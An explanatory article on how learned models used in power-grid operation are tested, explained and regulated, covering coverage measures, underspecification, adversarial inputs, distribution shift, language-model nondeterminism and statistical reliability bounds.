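# Testing and explaining AI in regulated critical infrastructure: technical limits and regulatory requirements

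## How AI in infrastructure differs from conventional software

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks whose failure would endanger lives or essential services, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and nuclear plants. The computers and devices that monitor or control their physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office computers that handle bills and e-mail. NIST, the US standards institute, counts industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as OT, and notes that every kind of critical infrastructure contains some OT.

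Regulators have long expected evidence that the software in critical infrastructure is safe, and engineers have reliable methods for supplying it. These methods depend on a person having written the program's rules and on other people being able to read them. Operators are now adding learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from written rules, so part of the usual evidence does not exist. Testing and explaining AI in regulated infrastructure largely means finding out how much of that evidence other methods can replace.

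### Where operators use AI now

Grid operators now use AI forecasts in daily operation. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and solar output changes quickly with cloud cover. In November 2025, a machine-learning forecaster called Quartz Solar went live in the control room of Britain's National Energy System Operator, where it supports work from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), published by the tool's non-profit developer, Open Climate Fix, explains that it combines weather data with live satellite images and refines its forecasts minute by minute, while older methods relied on weather predictions that came only every few hours. By the developer's own estimates, the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as the earlier forecasts and saves £30 million a year or more. The forecasts also help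 the operator decide how much reserve capacity to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), so a forecast that overestimates solar output would leave the grid with too little reserve.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, forecasts from two hours to a week ahead how much energy its batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool that averages the forecasts of seven different models and uses a neural network as an extra source for some extreme weather.

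ERCOT is also moving towards AI in anomaly detection, the search for readings that do not fit the usual pattern. Its staff have used hand-written rules to check market prices for errors, but the process is slow and some errors could stay hidden for more than six months. In August 2025 ERCOT was developing a replacement that combines standard statistical tests with machine-learning models.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a maintenance system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them first. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. The automatic rerouting makes it unusual. Stewart and colleagues find that the industry is still cautious about fully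 autonomous control, and in most of these uses the model's output goes to a person, who controls the equipment.

Advice to control-room staff is the least settled use. Much of the recent work relies on large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a written request. California's grid operator has piloted an assistant that picks out the important points from free-form outage reports. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has a demonstration program that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms, and its latest additions include "basic suggested actions" (EPRI, 2026). In an example from Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a US national laboratory's prototype detects a falling grid frequency, proposes a change in generation and waits for the operator to answer yes or no.

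Engineers sort industrial computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, control-room systems at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. Some modern level 1 controllers already run small pre-trained models, for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state.

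### How engineers assure conventional safety software

An earthing switch connects a high-voltage line to the ground so that crews can work on it. Closing the switch onto a live line causes a violent short circuit. To prevent this, engineers add an interlock, logic that blocks an action until set conditions hold. This one might let the switch close only when the line's circuit breaker and disconnector (a second gap in the circuit) are both open and a sensor detects no voltage on the line.

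The work starts with a written requirement: the controller shall permit the switch to close if, and only if, all three conditions hold. Three yes-or-no conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and that one sentence settles the right answer for all eight. It is therefore a complete specification, a precise statement of what the system must do for every input it may receive. A programmer turns it into one line of code:

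permit = breaker_open AND disconnector_open AND no_voltage

Someone then records the link between the line of code and its requirement in both directions, which engineers call tracing. Tracing exposes unfulfilled requirements and unrequested code. Someone other than the author reviews the line against the requirement. That review takes a minute for this one line and can take months for a large system.

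The next step is testing. Structural coverage is the measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised, and it has stricter and looser forms. Suppose the programmer typed OR instead of the second AND, so that the absence of voltage alone would permit closing.

| Test | Breaker open | Disconnector open | No voltage | Correct result | Result with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | permit | permit |
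| 2 | no | no | no | block | block |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | block | permit |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | block | permit |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | block | permit |

Test 1 alone runs the whole program. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both possible results, and the faulty program passes both. Tests 3, 4 and 5 each change one condition from test 1 to check that it can block the switch by itself, and the faulty program fails all three. This stricter form of testing is called modified condition/decision coverage, and aviation authorities expect it for the most critical aircraft software. It needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. For 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests, compared with 1,048,576 for every combination.

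Conventional software can still fail. If a requirement doesn't account for a broken sensor that shows no voltage on a live line, the interlock can work exactly as specified and still be unsafe. Large programs also have too many possible inputs to test them all. But when something goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible and the requirement behind it, and correct them without rebuilding everything else.

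### An invented company with two learned models

A hypothetical transmission company owns high-voltage lines and uses two machine-learning models. System A forecasts electricity demand for each hour of the next day, and staff use the forecast to arrange reserve capacity. System B, an anomaly detector, takes in 200 measurements every minute, such as voltages, currents and temperatures. When the measurements resemble a developing fault, it recommends disconnecting a line, and the operator decides whether to do so. About 50 real faults occur each year.

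System B is meant for problems that develop slowly, such as an overheating joint. It does not replace the company's protective relays, which are conventional devices that cut off a short circuit within a fraction of a second.

An error in system A costs money or leaves reserves low, and the company finds out within about a day, when it compares the forecast with metered demand. It can make 8,760 such comparisons a year. System B makes 525,600 assessments a year, but there are only about 50 faults to find. A missed fault can wreck equipment or start a fire. Bad advice to disconnect a line also does harm, because the power shifts onto neighbouring lines and may overload them. If the operator follows advice to disconnect, the company may never learn whether a fault was developing unless a crew inspects the line and finds damage.

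### How training sets a model's parameters

The company can build system A by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to past cases with known answers. The simplest version is linear regression, a straight line through the data:

demand = *a* + *b* × temperature

The fitting procedure picks the values of *a* and *b* that bring the line closest to past demand. These two numbers are the model's parameters, and a person can read them. If *b* is −20, each extra degree lowers the forecast by 20 megawatts. An engineer who knows that air conditioning also raises demand in hot weather will see at once that the model is wrong to lower its forecast as hot days get hotter.

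A neural network has many more parameters, arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function. A common choice turns negative results into zero:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training starts with random weights, so the first forecasts are nonsense. The training program compares them with the demand on those past days and calculates a single measure of error, the loss *L*, often the average of the squared errors. It then works out how *L* would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

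new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. After many thousands of rounds, the loss nearly stops falling. Engineers then check the network on data they kept out of training, freeze its weights and install it.

For system B, the company has few faults to use as examples. ERCOT describes one way around this, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error signals an anomaly. But the error measures how unusual the readings are, not how dangerous. A rare but harmless switching operation may produce a large error, and a fault that begins with ordinary-looking readings may produce a small one.

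Whichever way the company trains system B, the result is a file of numbers. A small network with 200 inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and a single output (a fault score) has 20,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 30,301 parameters. Anyone with the file can print them all. The difficulty is that a weight means nothing on its own. Take a tiny network that compares the currents at the two ends of a line, *x*₁ and *x*₂, because a difference between them suggests that current is escaping through a fault:

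max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

A patient reader can work out that this is the size of the difference. Now take another:

0.5 × max(0, 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₂) + 2 × max(0, 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₁)

Every weight has changed, but the output is the same for every possible input. The network's behaviour depends on how the weights combine. In a network with two neurons, a person can follow how they combine. In system B, each neuron in the first layer mixes 200 measurements and feeds 100 further neurons, and nothing in the training ties any one neuron to an idea such as "overheating joint". If there is a rule that a person would recognise, it is spread over thousands of numbers.

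### Deterministic, but without a specification

A neural network with frozen weights usually gives the same output for the same input, although engineers and regulators sometimes call neural networks non-deterministic. The network computes its output through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so the same 200 measurements give the same fault score today and next year.

Some AI systems can respond differently to the same input. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build randomness into the output of language models, so the same request does not always get the same response. A model that continues training while in service also changes. Rounding can cause differences too, because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. Processors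 that split a long sum into parallel pieces may add them in a different order each time. The effect is normally tiny, but it could move a score across the alarm threshold if the score is almost exactly on it. Engineers can remove this effect by fixing the order of addition.

The mistake leads to the wrong remedy. A regulator who demands determinism can get it from system B immediately, but will learn nothing about whether the advice is good.

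System B has no complete specification. The company wants it to advise disconnection when a line is developing a fault, but nobody has defined which combinations of 200 measurements should count as a developing fault. If engineers could write that down, they could program it and would hardly need a learned model. The training data replace the specification, but they are only examples, so nobody has decided what the right output is for readings unlike any of them.

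The model also lacks readable logic, so the methods that worked for the interlock fail. Tracing fails because every requirement, including the one to detect overheating joints, leads to all 30,301 parameters. A reviewer can check the multiplication code but has nothing to check the weights against. Structural coverage is almost meaningless because the program performs the same multiplications for every input. A single test can run every line of code without examining the model's behaviour on any other input.

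People wrote the software around the model, which collects the measurements, rejects impossible values, carries out the network's arithmetic and displays the advice. A regulator can therefore still ask for the full conventional evidence for all of it.

### Transparency, explainability and who needs them

ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt AI in its own operations partly because the models are hard to interpret and explain. Calls to fix this tend to confuse transparency with explainability, though a company can have one without the other.

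Transparency means disclosing what data and tests lie behind a system, what its limits are, and where the company uses it. Explainability is how far someone can give a particular person the reasons for a particular output. New York's utility regulator addressed transparency in September 2026, when it moved to require utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) notes that utilities use AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. A utility could report all these systems in full and still not know why one of them flagged a particular pylon. Conversely, a short decision tree, which is a list of if-then questions, provides complete reasons for each of its outputs, even if its owner never discloses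 that it exists.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not establish afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. The first two are record-keeping failures that a utility can fix by storing each input and output. Only the third requires explainability, and what counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking.

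A control-room operator has the least time. Kroposki's example of an alarm flood is 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Kroposki also draws on research in which experienced people decide quickly by recognising a similar earlier case. When system B recommends disconnecting a line, its operator needs to know which line and which measurements look wrong, how often such recommendations have been right, and whether current conditions lie within the system's operating domain. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the company has shown that the system works. The operator would not have time to use a full account of the calculation, even if one existed.

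The engineer who maintains system B has days rather than seconds to investigate, and cares less about any single alarm than about patterns across hundreds of them, such as whether the detector fails more often in cold weather or whether a replaced sensor has shifted its readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that without explainability such errors are hard to diagnose and correct, which can lengthen recovery after a failure.

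An accident investigator has to reconstruct a single decision, perhaps months later. This requires the exact 200 measurements, the model version, the score, what appeared on the screen and what the operator did next. Because system B is deterministic, an investigator with the stored inputs and the same weights can run it again, changing one measurement at a time to see which changes would have altered the advice. A language model with randomness in its output may give a different answer when rerun, so the investigator needs a record of the original text.

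The regulator has to decide whether the company may use system B, and on what conditions. That decision depends on how the system performs across its whole operating domain, how the company will notice when conditions move outside that domain, and what the fallback is. The fallback is the simpler automatic or manual control that takes over when staff switch the model off or stop trusting it. Reasons for one output are of little help in judging these things. Disclosure and testing cover most of them, and a regulator can ask for both even where nobody can explain any of the system's alarms.

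## Testing a learned model, and why the tests cannot be complete

Testing matters more for a learned model than for an interlock, because nobody can check the model's logic by reading it. A good test plan for system B starts before anyone runs the model and continues for as long as the company uses it. Even the best plan leaves almost all possible inputs untested. That is also true of conventional software, but there is much less reason to assume that a neural network will behave the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones.

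### Defining the operating domain and collecting data

The company begins by writing down the conditions in which it intends to use system B. The description has to cover which lines and transformers are in service, the mix of generation, the weather and the types of sensor, as well as the permitted range for each of the 200 measurements. Ranges alone are not enough because every reading can be ordinary while the combination is new, such as a summer-level current on a freezing day. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting instability, lists large data-centre loads, variable renewable output and extreme weather as sources of new operating conditions on power grids. If the company leaves out a condition, it usually finds out only when the detector starts giving bad advice and nobody can tell whether the tests covered that day's conditions.

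The company then needs test data that played no part in building the model. A common shortcut is to shuffle all the recorded minutes and set aside a random fifth, but this splits single faults across the training and test data. A joint that overheats for three hours produces 180 nearly identical snapshots, of which about 144 land in the training data and 36 in the test data, so the model scores well by recognising a fault it was trained on. Engineers can check for this by splitting the data again by whole events and by date. If the score drops sharply, the earlier one was inflated. Each time engineers adjust the model after seeing its test score, they also fit it slightly to the test cases, so they need a final test set that they use only once.

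Fault data is the scarcest. Five years of records contain about 250 faults, spread over many kinds of equipment, and may not include some emergencies. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that some high-impact control-room tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

### Testing rare and disturbed inputs

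A model can perform well on average but poorly in winter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe stress tests that can reveal such weaknesses. Engineers can break the results down by group, which for system B might mean by season, line or make of sensor. They can test the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as records from a region with different equipment. They can also change one thing in a single input and check the response. For example, if a joint's temperature rises and everything else stays the same, system B's fault score should not fall.

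Power-grid researchers have begun to expect some testing on conditions absent from training. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reproduces an evaluation checklist for grid AI, along with the paper's own answers. One item is whether the tests included at least one grid layout, generation mix or operating regime that was not in the training data. This is a minimal requirement, since success on one unfamiliar layout is little evidence of success on another.

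Engineers also test the model on damaged data, with missing values, swapped channels or dead sensors. These tests cover only the faults they think to simulate. For example, they may represent a dead sensor by a zero, which is easy to spot, when the real sensor freezes at its last normal value. They learn this when a line fails in service and they find an hour of identical readings in the stored inputs.

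### From simulation to the live control room

Simulation can supply faults that have never happened on the company's own lines. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to start with simple simulations on dedicated test equipment, which they can repeat quickly, and then move on to more realistic hardware-in-the-loop tests. In these tests, engineers connect real controllers and communication equipment to a simulated grid.

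Simulated readings are often too clean, and the model may learn patterns specific to the simulator instead of the signs of a fault. A model with this problem usually scores near-perfectly on simulated faults and much lower on recorded ones, so the company should keep some recorded faults for this comparison. Hardware tests reveal other problems, such as measurements that arrive late or in the wrong order. To find them, engineers run the same event through the hardware and through the office version of the model. If the scores differ, the model is receiving different inputs.

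System B should run on live data only after that, and at first in shadow operation, where the company records the model's advice but hides it from the operators. Because nobody acts on the advice, the company can see what happens without it, which it often cannot do once operators start disconnecting lines. However, the company can expect only 12 or 13 real faults in three months, too few for a firm estimate of how many the model misses. The model makes 131,400 assessments in the same period, so false alarms show up much sooner. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of assessments, there will be about 131 of them, or about ten for every real fault. Shadow operation also can't show how operators would react to the advice, because they don't see it.

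### Retesting after a change

Retraining system B can change all 30,301 parameters at once, so the existing test results then apply to a model the company no longer uses.

The company should compare the new version's individual outputs with the old version's, as well as their overall scores. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends this comparison and warns against treating models as interchangeable just because their accuracy is similar. Two versions that are each right 99% of the time can still disagree in up to 2% of cases, which for system B means up to 10,512 assessments a year. The company should run both versions on the same stored snapshots, including every past fault, and have an engineer review the disagreements. Otherwise, it may not notice that a new version catches last month's missed fault but misses one that the old version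 caught, because the overall score can still go up.

The same paper advises developers to keep a separate record of each source of randomness in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data, and to record the software and hardware used. Without these records, the company may be unable to rebuild a model that it later needs to investigate.

The model also needs retesting after a software update or when a new power line or type of sensor is added, even if its weights have not changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting performance and safety thresholds in advance, so that staff know when to go back to a system without AI.

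### Why testers cannot group a network's inputs

If each of system B's 200 measurements arrives as a 12-bit number, it can take 2¹² = 4,096 values. The number of possible snapshots is therefore

4,096²⁰⁰ = 2²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷²²

Most snapshots of the 200 measurements are physically impossible, because the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out. But if only 20 of the measurements could vary freely, about 10⁷² snapshots would remain. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ tests.

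Conventional programs have the same problem, and testers deal with it by grouping inputs that the program handles the same way. For example, a program that disconnects a line when a 12-bit current reading exceeds 1,000 has two groups of readings, 0 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 4,095. A tester who has read that rule can try 0, 1,000, 1,001 and 4,095 and be fairly sure of the rest. Testing 400 and 401 separately would add nothing, because the program doesn't distinguish between them.

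A neural network has something like branches. A neuron that computes max(0, …) is off when its weighted sum is negative and on when it is positive. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to one linear formula, so the patterns divide the possible inputs into regions. System B has 200 such neurons and up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰. Nobody could test every region even once, and one test per region would not be enough. The score varies within a region and can cross the alarm threshold there, so the system can give correct advice for one input and miss a fault for another in the same region.

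These regions also have no link to any requirement. They are a by-product of training, whereas an engineer chose the limit of 1,000 for a reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports preliminary evidence that when a network's behaviour is divided finely, inputs that cause errors appear throughout the divisions, while natural examples are very sparse. If the network handles one natural example correctly, a tester therefore can't assume that it will handle nearby inputs correctly.

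### What coverage measures show

An experiment in *DeepXplore* (2017) shows how little code coverage reveals about a network. The researchers ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. In every network, the ten inputs ran 100% of the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons.

The researchers proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold *t* in at least one test:

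neuron coverage = neurons with output above *t* in at least one test ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same network and input produce 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. The measure also counts each neuron separately, though a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons combine.

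Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether tests with higher neuron coverage are better tests. They took two standard algorithms that alter an input until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They used these to generate 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that read handwritten digits, classify photographs or steer cars. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less realistic. The study counted a defect as an altered input that the network got wrong, so the result may not hold for other kinds of fault. The researchers do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as a target.

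Others have since proposed many refinements. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the empirical evidence on them as generally "discouraging". In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that extra tests can lower a leading newer measure, which is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's inventors avoided this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from it when to stop.

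Kim and colleagues also note that the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing coverage measures, so a better measure may still be found. But *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage, by any measure, may only mean that the test data share the biases of the training data. For example, if a network was trained on data without ice storms, a test set that also lacks them can still activate every neuron.

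For now a regulator could not set a sensible pass mark for neuron coverage, because the results vary too widely between networks and test sets. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a complete test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached 57.7% coverage on one network, while the complete test set for malicious documents reached 100%.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same joint agree in all of the company's records. One model bases its fault score on sensor 1, another on sensor 2, and a third on the average. All three get identical test scores. Then the joint reaches 100 °C while sensor 1 is stuck at 20 °C. If the alarm threshold is 80 °C, the model that uses sensor 2 raises the alarm. The other two miss the fault, because sensor 1 reads 20 °C and the average is 60 °C. All three models fit the training data equally well, so which one the company got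 depended on chance details of the training.

The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. To measure it, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance choices. The models scored almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. Scores on the standard test did not reliably predict which models would do better on the pixelated images.

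An experiment with medical images is closer to the case of a company that replaces its sensors. The researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Results varied more between the models on this camera than on the standard test. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the new one.

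Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues found the same problem in individual cases, even without a new camera (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025). They trained 1,500 medical-image models in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, with 1,000 models, only two had a measurably different accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases in which the answer depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. This is partly because small test sets cannot separate good models from worse ones. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A company with only 50 faults a year to test on has a similar problem.

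To study resistance to small input changes, Le and Cao trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, again with different seeds (*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, 2026). They then used a program that tries to prove that no change below a set size can alter a network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. The share of inputs for which the proof succeeded averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share of successful proofs. The program had five minutes per input, so a missing proof doesn't always mean that the network is vulnerable, but the networks still differ far more than one would expect from their accuracy.

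The company should therefore test the exact file that it will install. A supplier's results for another model are not a substitute, even if that model has the same design and was trained on the same data. The company can also train several models and send any snapshot on which they disagree to an engineer, much as Lockfisch and colleagues propose for doctors. This won't catch errors that all the models share, which Lockfisch and colleagues also found in their study.

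### Small changes that flip the output

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model go wrong. They work because a model adds up many small effects. Take a fault score that is a weighted sum of 200 measurements, each with a weight of +0.5 or −0.5. Random noise of 0.01 in each measurement mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.07. Now raise every measurement that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other one by 0.01. All the effects point the same way, and the score moves by

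200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1

That is 14 times as much, from changes of the same size. A neural network is more complicated, but within each of its regions it is also a linear formula. Tests with random noise are therefore unlikely to find the worst cases, so engineers have to search for them deliberately.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, ran such a search on a network that estimates the voltages and power flows on a small test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Parker looked for the smallest change to a training example that would make the network report an acceptable voltage, at least 94% of the nominal value, when the true voltage was 90% or lower. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, most of which required changing no more than two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 4% of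 the nominal value was enough.

The experiment covers one model on a very small grid and required full access to the network's weights. But Parker held the loads fixed and expects a freer search would find worse cases. All the inputs stayed within the grid's permitted ranges, so an operator could in principle choose such settings without any attacker.

Control rooms in power systems routinely check whether their readings are consistent with one another under the laws of physics, a defence that image recognition lacks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) shows that a simple attack that works well on images rarely succeeds against a detector of false grid data, and that larger changes make the readings look increasingly inconsistent. However, researchers have adapted a stronger attack that gets past the check. The check would not help in Parker's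 cases, where the readings are true and consistent and only the network's estimate is wrong.

### Changed conditions and slow drift

Suppose two identical lines carry 300 megawatts between them, 150 each. If one goes out of service, the other carries all 300, so the correct output changes even though generation and demand do not. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) calls this an operator shift, where "operator" means the rule that turns inputs into outputs. A monitor that only checks whether generation and demand look familiar will not detect it. The paper adds that giving the model the new layout as an input does not solve the problem by itself. Training on every layout soon becomes impractical, because a grid with 100 lines has 4,950 ways to lose two of them and 161,700 ways to lose three.

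Changes in demand can do as much damage. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) compares machine-learning methods for choosing the cheapest generator settings that keep a grid within its limits. On a 118-bus test grid with a simplified model of the physics, an ordinary neural network's prediction error was 0.711% under the conditions it had trained for and 78.020% when demand rose beyond them. Networks trained with penalties for breaking physical limits broke those limits about as badly as the ordinary network did. Under a milder change, where loads varied more widely, errors and violations typically doubled or tripled.

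*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks that calculate power flows, used summer and winter data and found that a change of load alone had little effect. The worst case was a change of layout and load together, and the study concluded that existing networks are not reliable enough for direct use in practice. The two results on load need not conflict, because the tasks and the size of the changes differ. But a general claim that a model copes with changes in demand is of little use, so the test report has to state which changes the engineers tried and how large they were.

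Conditions can also change gradually, as sensors age or customers install solar panels. The resulting loss of accuracy is called model drift. In system A, the daily comparison with metered demand soon reveals it. System B has about four real faults to detect each month. If its detection rate fell from 90% to 70%, the average number missed would rise from 0.4 to 1.2 a month, which staff could easily attribute to chance. The company therefore has to watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the usual range of a measurement or in the number of alarms.

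### Why a language model's answers vary between runs

Suppose the company adds a language model that answers operators' questions about alarms. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The software normally picks one at random, choosing the more probable ones more often. Developers can turn off the random choice so that the software always picks the most probable one. The same question should then always get the same answer, but on most online services the answer can still vary.

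In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an explanation of why a language model set to always choose the most probable word can still answer the same prompt differently. The main cause is variation in server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests arrive. The software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding in the last digits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen. Because every later word depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may then change too. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors, which may finish their additions in a different order each time, but Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that the operations responsible for this effect are usually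 absent when a language model produces an answer.

According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different answers. All the answers matched once the software did its calculations the same way for every batch size, but this required about 34% more processing.

In a control room that shares its server with other users, a storm brings more alarms and more questions, so the batches differ from those on the quiet afternoon when an engineer ran the tests, and the model's answers may differ too. The engineer can repeat each question many times under realistic load, or the company can require software whose results don't depend on the batch. The second option makes a test repeatable, but only for the exact wording tested, because a rephrased question is a new input to the model.

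## Calculating how much reliability a test record shows

Suppose system B misses none of the 50 faults in its first year. A detector that misses one fault in 50 on average has a 36% chance of doing the same, so this record doesn't show that system B is any better than that detector. To use the record, a reviewer has to work out which miss rates it rules out.

### The bound for tests without a failure

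Engineers call each occasion on which a safety system has to act a demand. For system B, a demand is a real fault. If the detector misses any given fault with probability *p*, and the faults are independent of one another, it detects *n* faults in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out every value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

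(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 50 faults without a miss, the bound is about 6% (5.8% without the approximation). To show at 95% confidence that system B misses at most one fault in 1,000, the company needs a record of 2,995 faults, all detected (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2). At 50 faults a year, that takes about 60 years. At 99% confidence, it takes 4,603 faults and about 92 years.

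The calculation assumes that the model stays the same throughout, that the faults are representative of future ones, and that they are independent. If one heatwave overheats 20 joints in the same way, a detector that catches the first will probably catch the rest, so the 20 faults provide little more evidence than one. If the year's 50 faults came from only 25 separate events, counting events instead of faults raises the bound from 5.8% to about 11%. A reviewer can check for independence by asking for the date, place and cause of each fault. It is also worth comparing the repair records with the alarms, because the company's count leaves out any misses it didn't notice.

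### What one miss does to the bound

If the detector misses one fault, the upper bound becomes the value of *p* at which a record with at most one miss has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 4.7/*n*.

| Record | Bound with no miss | Bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faults (1 year) | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 2,995 faults (60 years) | 0.10% | 0.16% |

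To get back to 0.10% after one miss, the company needs 4,742 faults in total, or about 95 years.

One miss in 50 is an observed rate of 2%. If the company's limit were 5%, the observed rate would be below it, but the upper bound of 9.1% would be above it. Comparing a failure rate with a limit therefore requires a bound on the uncertainty as well as an estimate, a point that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also makes about ordinary programs.

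The company might retrain the model after the miss and restart the count at zero. This can be more lenient than continuing the count. If the miss came at the 100th fault, a restart would require 3,095 faults in total instead of 4,742. The lower total assumes that retraining removed the weakness and added no other. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule from earlier work, which keeps the miss in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing.

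### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety requirements are far stricter, such as the usual one for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

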